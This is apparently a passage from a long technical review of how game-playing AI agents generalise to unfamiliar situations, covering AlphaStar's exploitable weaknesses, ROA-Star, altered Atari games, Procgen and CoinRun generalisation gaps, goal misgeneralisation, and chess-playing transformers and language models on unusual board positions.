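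This is the best evidence in the AlphaStar paper that league training helps against strategies outside the league, but the test is fairly gentle. A main agent counts as having beaten a strategy even if it wins only 81 of 160 games. The validation agents followed recognisable human strategies, and the main agents had also learned from human games, so the opponents were new but their style of play was not entirely unfamiliar. Nobody trained the validation agents to find AlphaStar's weaknesses, so the test couldn't show what a determined opponent might find.

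### TLO, MaNa and a different agent every game

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, using an earlier version that could play only Protoss against Protoss on one map. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally played Zerg, 5–0. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who was among the ten strongest Protoss players according to DeepMind, also 5–0.

DeepMind used a different agent for each of the ten games, drawing them from the strongest mixture it could find in the league. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on an esports site, describes one that massed Disruptors, a unit with a powerful delayed explosion, and others that massed Stalkers, which can teleport short distances. A commenter there said that TLO didn't know the agents were changing and played as if facing the same one throughout.

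So in these matches the human players were the ones facing unfamiliar play. A weakness that MaNa spotted in the first game might not have existed in the agent he played next. The 10–0 score was achieved by ten agents that each played once, so it is weak evidence that any one of them could have withstood a player who knew its habits.

Speed helped AlphaStar as well. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that in every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it performed nearly 500 actions a minute or more during its fastest five seconds of combat. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly matched that rate in combat. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions, but MaNa thought unit control had made the difference. An agent that wins most even fights can win games despite some poor decisions about what to build, so these games are weak evidence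 of how well AlphaStar adapted.

MaNa won a live rematch in January 2019 by repeatedly threatening AlphaStar's base with a flying transport. AlphaStar kept marching its whole army back and forth in response. This looks like a classic exploit, but the opponent was a new agent that had to control a camera for the first time. It had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa considers three explanations:

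- It couldn't manage the camera well enough.
- It needed more training. Agents with a similar amount of training had lost 94% of their league games against the ones that beat MaNa.
- The agents had always had flaws like this one, and MaNa had finally found one.

Korzekwa favours the first two but doesn't rule out the third. David Silver, the project's other leader, couldn't say which it was either. The camera lowered an agent's internal DeepMind rating only slightly. But those ratings came from games within the league, and if no league agent harassed its opponents the way MaNa did, the ratings wouldn't reveal this weakness in any version. Replaying MaNa's tactic against the ten earlier agents would have helped settle the matter.

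### Strategies the league didn't produce

The blogger orthonormal, who had watched many of the ladder games, wrote that AlphaStar had no decent response to strategies it hadn't developed in training. Orthonormal thought it had a few solid plans for each race, which it carried out superbly but hardly adapted to its opponent.

One example is AlphaStar's building placement. Misplacing a single building usually does little harm, and the harm shows up much later, so good placement is hard to learn from wins and losses. In one game, AlphaStar played Terran and trapped its own units with its factories. Terran players can lift factories off the ground, but AlphaStar destroyed one and then began rebuilding it before the units could get out. A reader traced this game to the version from the middle of league training, so it isn't direct evidence about the final agent. Another reader described a game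 in which AlphaStar built supply depots at the entrance to its base. People use depots there as a gate, raising them to keep enemies out. AlphaStar left a gap and raised the depots after the enemy had run through.

Both situations are ordinary. AlphaStar was trained on games in which thousands of people built at the entrance to their base, and it seems to have learned to do the same without learning what makes it useful.

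Orthonormal's second example was Zerg, a race that depends heavily on scouting and reacting. According to orthonormal, the league's Zerg agents never learned to do that well and settled on early attacks. The Terran and Protoss agents then had no good late-game Zerg opponent to practise against, which orthonormal thought made them weaker against human Zerg players.

The ladder results only partly support this. AlphaStar's Zerg agent had the lowest rating of the three, at 5,835, against 6,048 for Terran and 6,275 for Protoss. But the Protoss agent won 10 of its 12 games against Zerg players and had a slightly higher rating against them than against other Protoss players. The Terran agent won 10 of 15 games against Zerg. Its rating was lowest in that match-up, but only 20 points below its rating against Protoss. With so few games, these differences could easily be due to chance.

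Readers also corrected the claim about scouting. One pointed out that AlphaStar did look for approaching armies and moved to meet them, but thought it ignored enemy buildings, which reveal what is coming later. The reader withdrew the second point after Vinyals and TLO, who had joined the project, showed examples of AlphaStar checking for particular buildings early in a game, though they agreed that scouting was one of its weaker skills. A fair criticism is that AlphaStar scouted less well than it did other things and often made little use of what it saw.

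Dave Churchill, who researches game-playing AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. MaNa said of the ladder version, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses." In games from accounts that players suspected were AlphaStar, Korzekwa noticed that the agent sometimes blocked itself into its base or stuck with a failing plan.

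The clearest case is the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player sneaks a worker towards the enemy base and builds Photon Cannons, normally defensive turrets, close enough to attack it. The defender has to notice early. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, went through DeepMind's released ladder games and found Grandmaster players beating AlphaStar easily with this strategy. (The released games come from three stages of training, so these losses don't necessarily belong to the final version.)

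But a cannon rush was hardly an unseen strategy. DeepMind included it among the 17 strategies used for validation, and agents in the league behind the December 2018 matches had favoured such rushes early on before dropping them. Perhaps the main agents lost the ability to defend against rushes once these became rare, despite the games set aside to prevent that, or perhaps people carried out the rush differently from the league's agents. Either way, "strategies it didn't evolve" describes the problem too narrowly, because AlphaStar could also be weak against strategies that its training had produced and then abandoned.

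### Four wins against Serral

Soon after the ladder results came out, a newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1. Orthonormal had written that AlphaStar practically never beat the very best players, and had guessed that DeepMind was giving up on trying to beat them. After this match, orthonormal withdrew the guess but stood by the rest.

The games provide evidence for both sides. AlphaStar won all three games it played as Protoss, its best race, with excellent economic play and unit control. It narrowly won its one game as Zerg with an early attack. Its loss came as Terran and fits orthonormal's account well. AlphaStar built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, and kept building them while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Orthonormal also saw the wrong mix of units and gaps between buildings in some of the games AlphaStar won.

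Another reader doubted that the score meant much, because Serral had no warm-up and wasn't using his own equipment. A streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event, also without preparation, won 7–3 and seemed to have worked out how to beat it by the end. The reader expected the streamer to win more than 90 of another 100 games.

Neither score is decisive, because a player would win at least four of five games against an equal opponent about 19% of the time, and at least seven of ten about 17% of the time. We learn more from the Terran loss than from the overall score, because it shows AlphaStar repeating a response that had stopped working.

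### Better exploiters and better scouting

Several later projects tried to improve the league. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a league with much less computing power and gave the exploiters a wider range of human styles to start from. Huang and colleagues at Tencent went further with ROA-Star, which addresses the complaints that AlphaStar's exploiters missed weaknesses and that AlphaStar reacted poorly to its opponents' actions.

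The first complaint is about how DeepMind interpreted one of its results. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar, but suspected that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses. An exploiter that starts from imitation and explores without constraints is unlikely to find a winning plan against a strong opponent.

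Some exploiters were therefore given a specific strategy to pursue. One group started from the main agent's own network and refined the details of strategies that the main agent already won with. A second group practiced strategies that the main agent carried out badly, earning reward for each correct step in the build order up to the first mistake. This group explored plans that the league might otherwise never have tried.

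To improve reactions, Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to predict what the opponent was hiding, including its units, research and important buildings. The main agent received this network's summary of the opponent's strategy. It also earned a reward for useful scouting. If $H(t)$ is the error in the prediction at time $t$, the reward every 30 seconds is

$$\max\bigl(H(t) - H(t_{\min}),\,0\bigr),$$

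where $t_{\min}$ is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is smallest. The agent gains by seeing things that improve the prediction, and loses nothing if the prediction gets worse, which tends to happen anyway as a game grows more complicated.

In one comparison, opponents followed fixed strategies and had trained without exploiters, much like DeepMind's validation agents. Both main agents had trained for five days:

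| Opponent's strategy | Rebuilt AlphaStar | With opponent prediction and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Massed Void Rays (flying units) | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine (invisible attackers) | 50% | 56% |
| Teleporting Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Massed Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

The improvement is modest except against Stalkers, where the rebuilt AlphaStar had a serious weakness. Better scouting seems to help most when the usual plan is bad.

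After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents of ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar against every agent from both leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent, while ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its own. This supports the suspicion about exploiters, because ROA-Star's exploiters gave the main agent evenly matched opponents for longer than AlphaStar's did. But the original AlphaStar trained for 44 days with more computing power, so its lowest win rate may have been above 1%.

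After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, which gave them time to learn how it played. All the games were on a single map, with both sides using Protoss, and Huang and colleagues encouraged the players to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also successfully defended against a professional's cannon rush.

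ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players got to know it. It won a best-of-five match against each of them, so if those were the first five games, Jieshi and MacSed each won at least eight of the remaining 15. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. That's a reasonable description of 20 games, but it's hard to know whether the win rate would have kept falling. Unlike AlphaStar's ladder games, these games tested the agent against players who had a chance to learn how it played, and ROA-Star lost its early advantage without collapsing.

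### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the newest StarCraft II agents use language models, and they are much weaker players than AlphaStar. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the state of the game five seconds after each action it is considering. This resembles the "if I do this, then that happens" thinking that orthonormal found missing in AlphaStar. In 100 games against the built-in "very hard" computer opponent, the agent won 23%, compared with 5% for the same language model without the predictions. Another agent, described in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), also played against built-in opponents, mostly at two lower settings. AlphaStar's agents had beaten the built-in "elite" opponent in 96% of Protoss games after imitation training, before any reinforcement learning. The language-model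 agents' losses are therefore more likely to reflect weak play in general than trouble with new situations.

More relevant evidence about leagues comes from other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that froze the highest-rated league-trained agent in a two-player game and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The league had made its agent more robust than the one it started from, but the new opponent still ended up winning about 94% of the time.

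*VGC-Bench* (2025) found the same in competitive Pokémon, where new opponents won nearly 100% of their games against each of four strong agents. These agents hadn't trained in a league with exploiters, but the best had practised against its own past versions. That agent won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

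The Generals.io agent, which trained without a league, did better against people. Straka and colleagues report that, besides playing a long series against Mithraaaa, it won 32 of 50 games against shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating on the game's ladder.

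## Altered games and levels kept out of training

When AlphaStar lost to Serral as Terran, it had built the wrong units, but it was also facing a world champion in a game unlike any it had played. Nobody can replay that match with only one of those things changed. In a controlled test, the experimenter changes one feature of a game, keeps the rest fixed and compares the agent's scores. If the score reliably falls, the change is responsible. The experimenter can also try changes that no opponent could bring about.

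These experiments have mostly used small agents in simple games. They show what reinforcement learning can produce, but not how OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would have scored.

### Amidar with one line filled in

Witty and colleagues, who proposed the division into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states, tried it out in 2018 on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time they cross each line segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the game. Witty and colleagues wrote a close copy of Amidar in which they could move, add or remove things.

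The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which receives the last four screen images, estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring, and makes the move with the highest estimate. It trained for about 50 million moves. Every game began in the same position and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so an agent could score well by repeating one good route.

The researchers then made five kinds of change before play began:

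- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path.
- They added a new line segment.
- They filled in between one and four segments, as if the player had already crossed them.
- They started the player somewhere else, away from the enemies.

The last two changes hurt the agent's performance most. Filling in a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left the board slightly closer to completion. On boards like this, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a single segment.

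The agent's estimates of its future reward were also wrong. Witty and colleagues measured the value-estimate error, $\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$, or predicted reward minus actual reward. In ordinary games the errors were small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states the agent always predicted too much, and the error was largest where it played worst. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because if the prediction stays the same while the reward falls, the error grows by the amount lost. Still, the agent's estimates did not indicate that it would play badly.

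The researchers also compared the activity in the network's last layer across states. The boards where the agent did worst produced activity far from anything in training. This distance is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a board is, though it only works for one network at a time.

Several changes to training helped a little, such as using a smaller network. Starting each training game with 50 random moves helped most. It nearly doubled the agent's reward on the altered boards and in positions that people had reached before handing over control. Longer training improved the agent's score in the normal game but slightly lowered its scores elsewhere.

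These results fit local memorisation well. The agent had good responses near its usual route, and the random moves gave it more positions to learn from. But a game that always starts the same way is close to the worst case for generalisation. OpenAI Five's training games varied far more, so one small change might not have harmed its play as badly.

### Familiar games made easier

We learn little when an agent does worse at a harder version of a game, because a player who understood the game might do worse too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore mostly made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their software, HackAtari, alters Atari games by overwriting values in memory while the game runs.

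Researchers tested agents trained with six deep learning algorithms on 17 games, with one to four changes to each. One algorithm's agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and had never met the altered versions. For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games, first in its original form and then with one change.

Overall performance fell for all six algorithms. IMPALA held up best but still lost more than half its margin over random play on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People's scores rose sharply in 11 games, rose less in two, and fell in two.

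Here are some of the scores, before and after the change. PPO is the learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
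| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The PPO agent crossed about 31 times through moving traffic, but only about eight times when the cars were standing still.

Pong is the case where we best understand what went wrong. It is a simple version of table tennis, with scores from −21 to 21, and the agent seems to have learned a shortcut:

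1. The opponent is a short program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it.
2. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball.
3. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle earns about as much reward as one that follows the ball, so training doesn't correct it.
4. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where it is, and the agent misses.

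This shortcut is hard to spot without changing the game. Researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. In Pong these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which is also what we'd expect from an agent that doesn't use the shortcut.

The comparison with people is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The human players all played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also had 15 minutes to get used to the change, while the agents' policies were frozen. Most of them were beginners with a lot of room to improve. On the altered Pong, people scored −12 and the PPO agent −15, so both were losing badly.

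The study does show convincingly how far the agents' scores fell. In Boxing, a PPO agent went from 99 points to −1 when its boxer changed colour, a drop that beginners' practice can't explain.

The drops also varied widely between agents. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475, but the PPO agent's only from 1,406 to 1,158. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received the positions and types of objects, or simplified images of them, instead of the raw screen. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still affected them.

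### Thousands of levels

Changing a game by hand tests one kind of novelty at a time. Researchers can also have a program generate thousands of levels, train an agent on some of them and test it on the rest. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt.

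The result they cared about was the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average score on training levels} - \text{average score on held-out levels}.$$

The training levels and the levels kept out of training come from the same generator, so neither set should be harder on average. If an agent scores much higher on the training levels, it has learned things that only work on those levels.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of different sizes, always for 256 million steps, and then tested them zero-shot. These are the percentages of levels solved by agents with the better of their two main networks:

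| Training levels | Training levels solved | Held-out levels solved | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solves nearly all of them but does worse on new ones. With 16,000 training levels, this gap almost disappears. The agents trained for the same number of steps in each case, so the improvement came from the variety of levels, not from extra training.

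The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game and the network. A smaller network trained on 16,000 levels solved only 87.6% of held-out CoinRun levels. In a maze game that showed the agent only its immediate surroundings, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes. Randomness during training helped, as it had in Amidar. Making CoinRun agents act more randomly raised their held-out scores more than any standard method the researchers borrowed from image recognition.

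*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took up to 10,000 training levels. Larger networks generalised better.

In another of their experiments, agents played a fixed sequence of levels, as in most Atari games, and moved to the next level only after finishing the last. In most of the games they became competent at the first several levels. But when the levels came in a random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Progress through a fixed sequence can therefore be a misleading measure of general skill. AlphaStar trained on only a few maps, though the earlier agents that accidentally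 played on unfamiliar maps still did fairly well.

### Procgen in 2026

Researchers still use this method. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes training agents on the first 200 levels of each Procgen game and testing them on other levels.

A small generalization gap can be misleading, because an agent that plays badly everywhere also has one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should also report how well random play does on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with random play.

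The result was worst in Heist, a maze game that pays 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. After 25 million steps of training, the agents averaged 6.94 on training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, and random play scored 3.15. So they had learned to complete about 69% of the levels they trained on, and gained nothing measurable on new ones. Agents that had trained for 8 million steps were already at chance on new levels, so the extra training went entirely into the familiar ones. (The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so training time wasn't the only difference.)

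Agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels of Miner, against 1.17 for random play, and were clearly above chance in five of the eight games. The result was uncertain in two others, and in Heist the agents ended up close to random play. Most of these agents had little training by the standards of the field, which probably lowered their scores. Short training doesn't seem to explain the Heist result, since Keshari notes that the original Procgen agents also ended up close to random play on new levels of Heist's easy version.

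Keshari's results also depended heavily on how the agents chose their moves. An agent can either sample each action at random from its policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, the same agents scored 5.93 when they sampled but 0.60, worse than random play, when they always took the most likely action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most likely action can get stuck repeating a mistake, while one that samples eventually escapes by chance.

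### Why the best policy in training can fail on a new level

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of failure. Their example is a robot that has to find and feed the otters in each zoo it visits. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map.

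In training the robot sees only a few zoos. It can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so using the map works better than looking through the windows, and ordinary reinforcement learning will teach it to rely on the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

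The map shows exactly where the otters are, so in one sense the robot has all the information it needs, but it is uncertain how to read the map. Many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos equally well but give different readings in new zoos. In effect, the robot is uncertain which of several possible games it is playing.

Ghosh and colleagues express this mathematically. Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let $M$ be a possible version of the game, of which some are more likely than others given $D$. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns in version $M$, then the reward we should expect from it at test time is

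$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right],$$

the average over every version that is still possible, weighted by how likely it is. (This assumes that the probabilities we start with are right.) The best policy for new levels maximises this average. Ordinary training maximises reward on the training levels alone, and the two can favour very different behaviour.

In their experiment, an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture, and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. A standard agent learns to label every training picture correctly on the first guess. When it gets a new picture wrong, it repeats the same wrong answer, because it never needed a second guess in training. Suppose there are ten labels, the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, and it gets 100 guesses per picture. It then loses 10 points per picture on average. An agent that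 crossed off each wrong answer would make at most nine mistakes on each picture it first got wrong, and so lose less than one point per picture on average.

This may be what happened to Keshari's Miner agents when they always took their most likely action. It could also help explain why random moves in training helped in both Amidar and CoinRun. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that noise makes an agent less sure of its situation during training, which may lead it to learn behaviour that still works when it is wrong about that situation. Their own remedy is to train a group of policies together to represent the agent's uncertainty, and it improved scores on new levels in several Procgen games.

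An agent can fail on new levels without having memorised anything like a list of moves. It may have learned a sensible general method, such as reading the map, but no fallback for when that method fails.

### The coin that moved

An agent can score highly on held-out levels without having learned the intended goal. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every level the generator can produce. Testing an agent on more held-out levels from the same generator therefore can't show which of the two it learned.

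Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by putting the coin in random places. Agents trained on normal levels still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent can't do anything useful in the new situation, as when the Amidar agent stood still.

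The score alone may not show whether an agent is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the test, a normally trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards and not get stuck.

The agent might have been running right to reach the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. So neither the agent's behaviour nor its reward estimates depended on the coin, and the two depended on different things.

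Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area in training before agents stopped simply heading for the usual corner.

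This limits what we can conclude from the CoinRun table. An agent that solves 98% of held-out levels has learned to handle new arrangements of platforms and enemies, because the training levels varied in those ways. It may not be able to handle changes to anything that stayed the same throughout training.

### Is an altered game a different task?

One could object that these failures are not faults, because the agents learned to earn reward in one game and the experimenters then tested them on another. On this view, failing at the second game does not show that an agent misunderstood the first.

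This objection is reasonable for some of the changes. Witty and colleagues themselves treat a change in the rules that govern what happens next as a separate problem, called transfer learning. But filling in a segment in Amidar doesn't change those rules. Partly filled boards come up in every game once the player starts moving, and the agent still has to cross the remaining segments.

One way to test the objection is to train a new agent on the altered game. If it does well, the game is playable with the same methods, and the first agent's low score must come from what it had learned. Witty and colleagues did this for each of their five changes. The agent trained on boards with filled-in segments collected 77% of the normal agent's usual reward, and the one trained with random starting positions collected 90%. The low scores on those boards therefore weren't due to the boards being unusually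 hard. (The agent trained with fewer enemies managed only 14%, so the test can't settle that case.)

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, an earlier paper on the same software, ran a similar check with PPO agents that had much less training:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered |
|---|---|---|---|
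| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, retraining brought the score back to about its original level. In Kangaroo, even an agent trained without enemies scored nothing, while people's average rose from 2,344 to 12,200. In the normal game an agent can earn points by punching monkeys, but without them it has to climb to the kangaroo's child before it earns much, and it may never get there by trial and error. So the zeros for Kangaroo in the 2025 study aren't good evidence of a failure to generalise, because the same kind of agent couldn't learn the easier game either.

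Retraining also doesn't show whether one policy could have handled both versions. For Pong, it seems one could, since the IMPALA agent in the later study trained only on the original game and still scored 6 on the altered one, down from 9. It evidently depended less on the opponent's paddle than the other agents did. The objection still has some force, because the opponent's behaviour is part of the environment the agent learned to exploit for reward. But players in a real match can change their behaviour at any time, so an agent's failure to hit the ball when its opponent stands still matters for any game with opponents.

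The agent's failure to go for the moved coin is the hardest case to call a fault. Nothing in training showed that the coin mattered and the right-hand side didn't. A person who had seen only those levels might guess the coin, but mainly from knowing what coins are for in video games, which the agent didn't know. This explains why the agent failed. The result is no evidence against the claim that the agent scores well in the game it trained on, but it matters a great deal to the claim that the agent understands CoinRun.

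## Board positions that normal play does not produce

In chess or Go, an experimenter can set up any legal position without changing the rules, so it is harder to object that the agent faces a different task. The agent's move is also easier to judge than an Atari score. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any person, can estimate how much a move worsens the player's position. A few small games have exact solvers, which calculate the best possible result from every position. With a solver, researchers can check directly whether an agent plays as well as possible, a condition Witty and colleagues could apply to large games only in theory.

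Chess also lets researchers test knowledge of the rules separately from skill, because a program that writes down chess moves, unlike an Atari agent, can make an illegal move.

Some of the systems in these tests learned from examples rather than from reward, so they differ from agents like OpenAI Five. Their results still show how well neural networks handle positions unlike any they trained on.

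### A network that learned chess by imitation

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to choose chess moves (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). It had about 270 million parameters and trained on roughly 525 million positions from games on the website Lichess. Given a text description of the board, it learned to predict the move that the chess engine Stockfish had picked as best. It did not look ahead or see earlier moves. It chose from a fixed list of 1,968 moves and could choose an illegal one.

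Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the transformer on positions like these and on stranger ones:

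| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
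| Boards full of white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In the last row of the table, White has a king, 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone black king. A player can have at most ten knights in a real game, so some of these positions are impossible to reach.

On the boards full of knights and rooks, the transformer chose a legal move 90% of the time. A random pick from the list of 1,968 moves would be legal about 1.5% of the time, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves. The transformer can't have done this by recalling similar boards, because training contained nothing close to them.

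The agent made mistakes on four of the 1,000 unusual puzzles. Each time, it tried to move a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields the king. It did not make this mistake in the other 338 cases with a pinned piece.

### Strategy adapts less well than rule-following

The right-hand column of the table is harder to interpret because it measures agreement with Stockfish, and a position may have several good moves. Puzzles usually have only one good move, which makes agreement more likely, whereas many moves are about equally good at the start of a game.

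Mészáros and colleagues therefore also counted how often the transformer's move was among Stockfish's top ten. For Chess960 starting positions, the figure was 89%. A high figure is easy to reach there, because there are at most 20 legal first moves and both programs rarely chose the eight that advance a pawn one square. A random choice among the other 12 would be in the top ten about 83% of the time.

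In 695 of the 959 shuffled starting positions (72%), the transformer advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares. Stockfish chose one of those moves in only 28% of the positions and spread its choices much more evenly. The transformer seems to have kept playing its usual openings even when the pieces behind the pawns had changed places.

Complete games test strategy better than single moves do. Mészáros and colleagues had the transformer play 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. It did worse in Chess960 even though full-strength Stockfish played each side's first ten moves in those games.

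It did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The transformer had never seen a board without a white king, and when it played Black it had a new goal. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it won only 76 of 500 games against weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants. It won 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black alone, but its table of results shows that this is the total.)

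So the transformer learned the rules well enough to follow them on very strange boards, but its strategy carried over only in part. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a later version of the same study, emphasizes this distinction more.

### The smaller gap on Lichess

The transformer's weakness in Chess960 looked smaller when Mészáros and colleagues let it play on Lichess. It was rated 1,550 in fast standard games, higher than 48.5% of players, and 1,571 in Chess960, higher than 42.9%. They think this is because people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, whereas Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way from any starting position. In Horde, the transformer was rated higher than only 8.4% of players.

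That is plausible, but these ratings are weak evidence for it. The transformer faced humans in only 14% of its standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and it played the rest against other programs. Its average opponent was rated 1,572 in standard chess and 2,041 in Chess960. The two ratings also come from separate groups of players, and each is based on about 100 games. The games against Stockfish are a better comparison, because the transformer met the same five opponents in both variants.

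### Language models on familiar and random boards

Pleiss and colleagues tested language models on well-known, near and far positions, the last with randomly scattered pieces. These models had much more trouble with the rules. The researchers measured the quality of a move by centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsens Stockfish's evaluation of the position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

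These are the average losses, with the share of illegal moves in brackets:

| Model | Well-known | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, least reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
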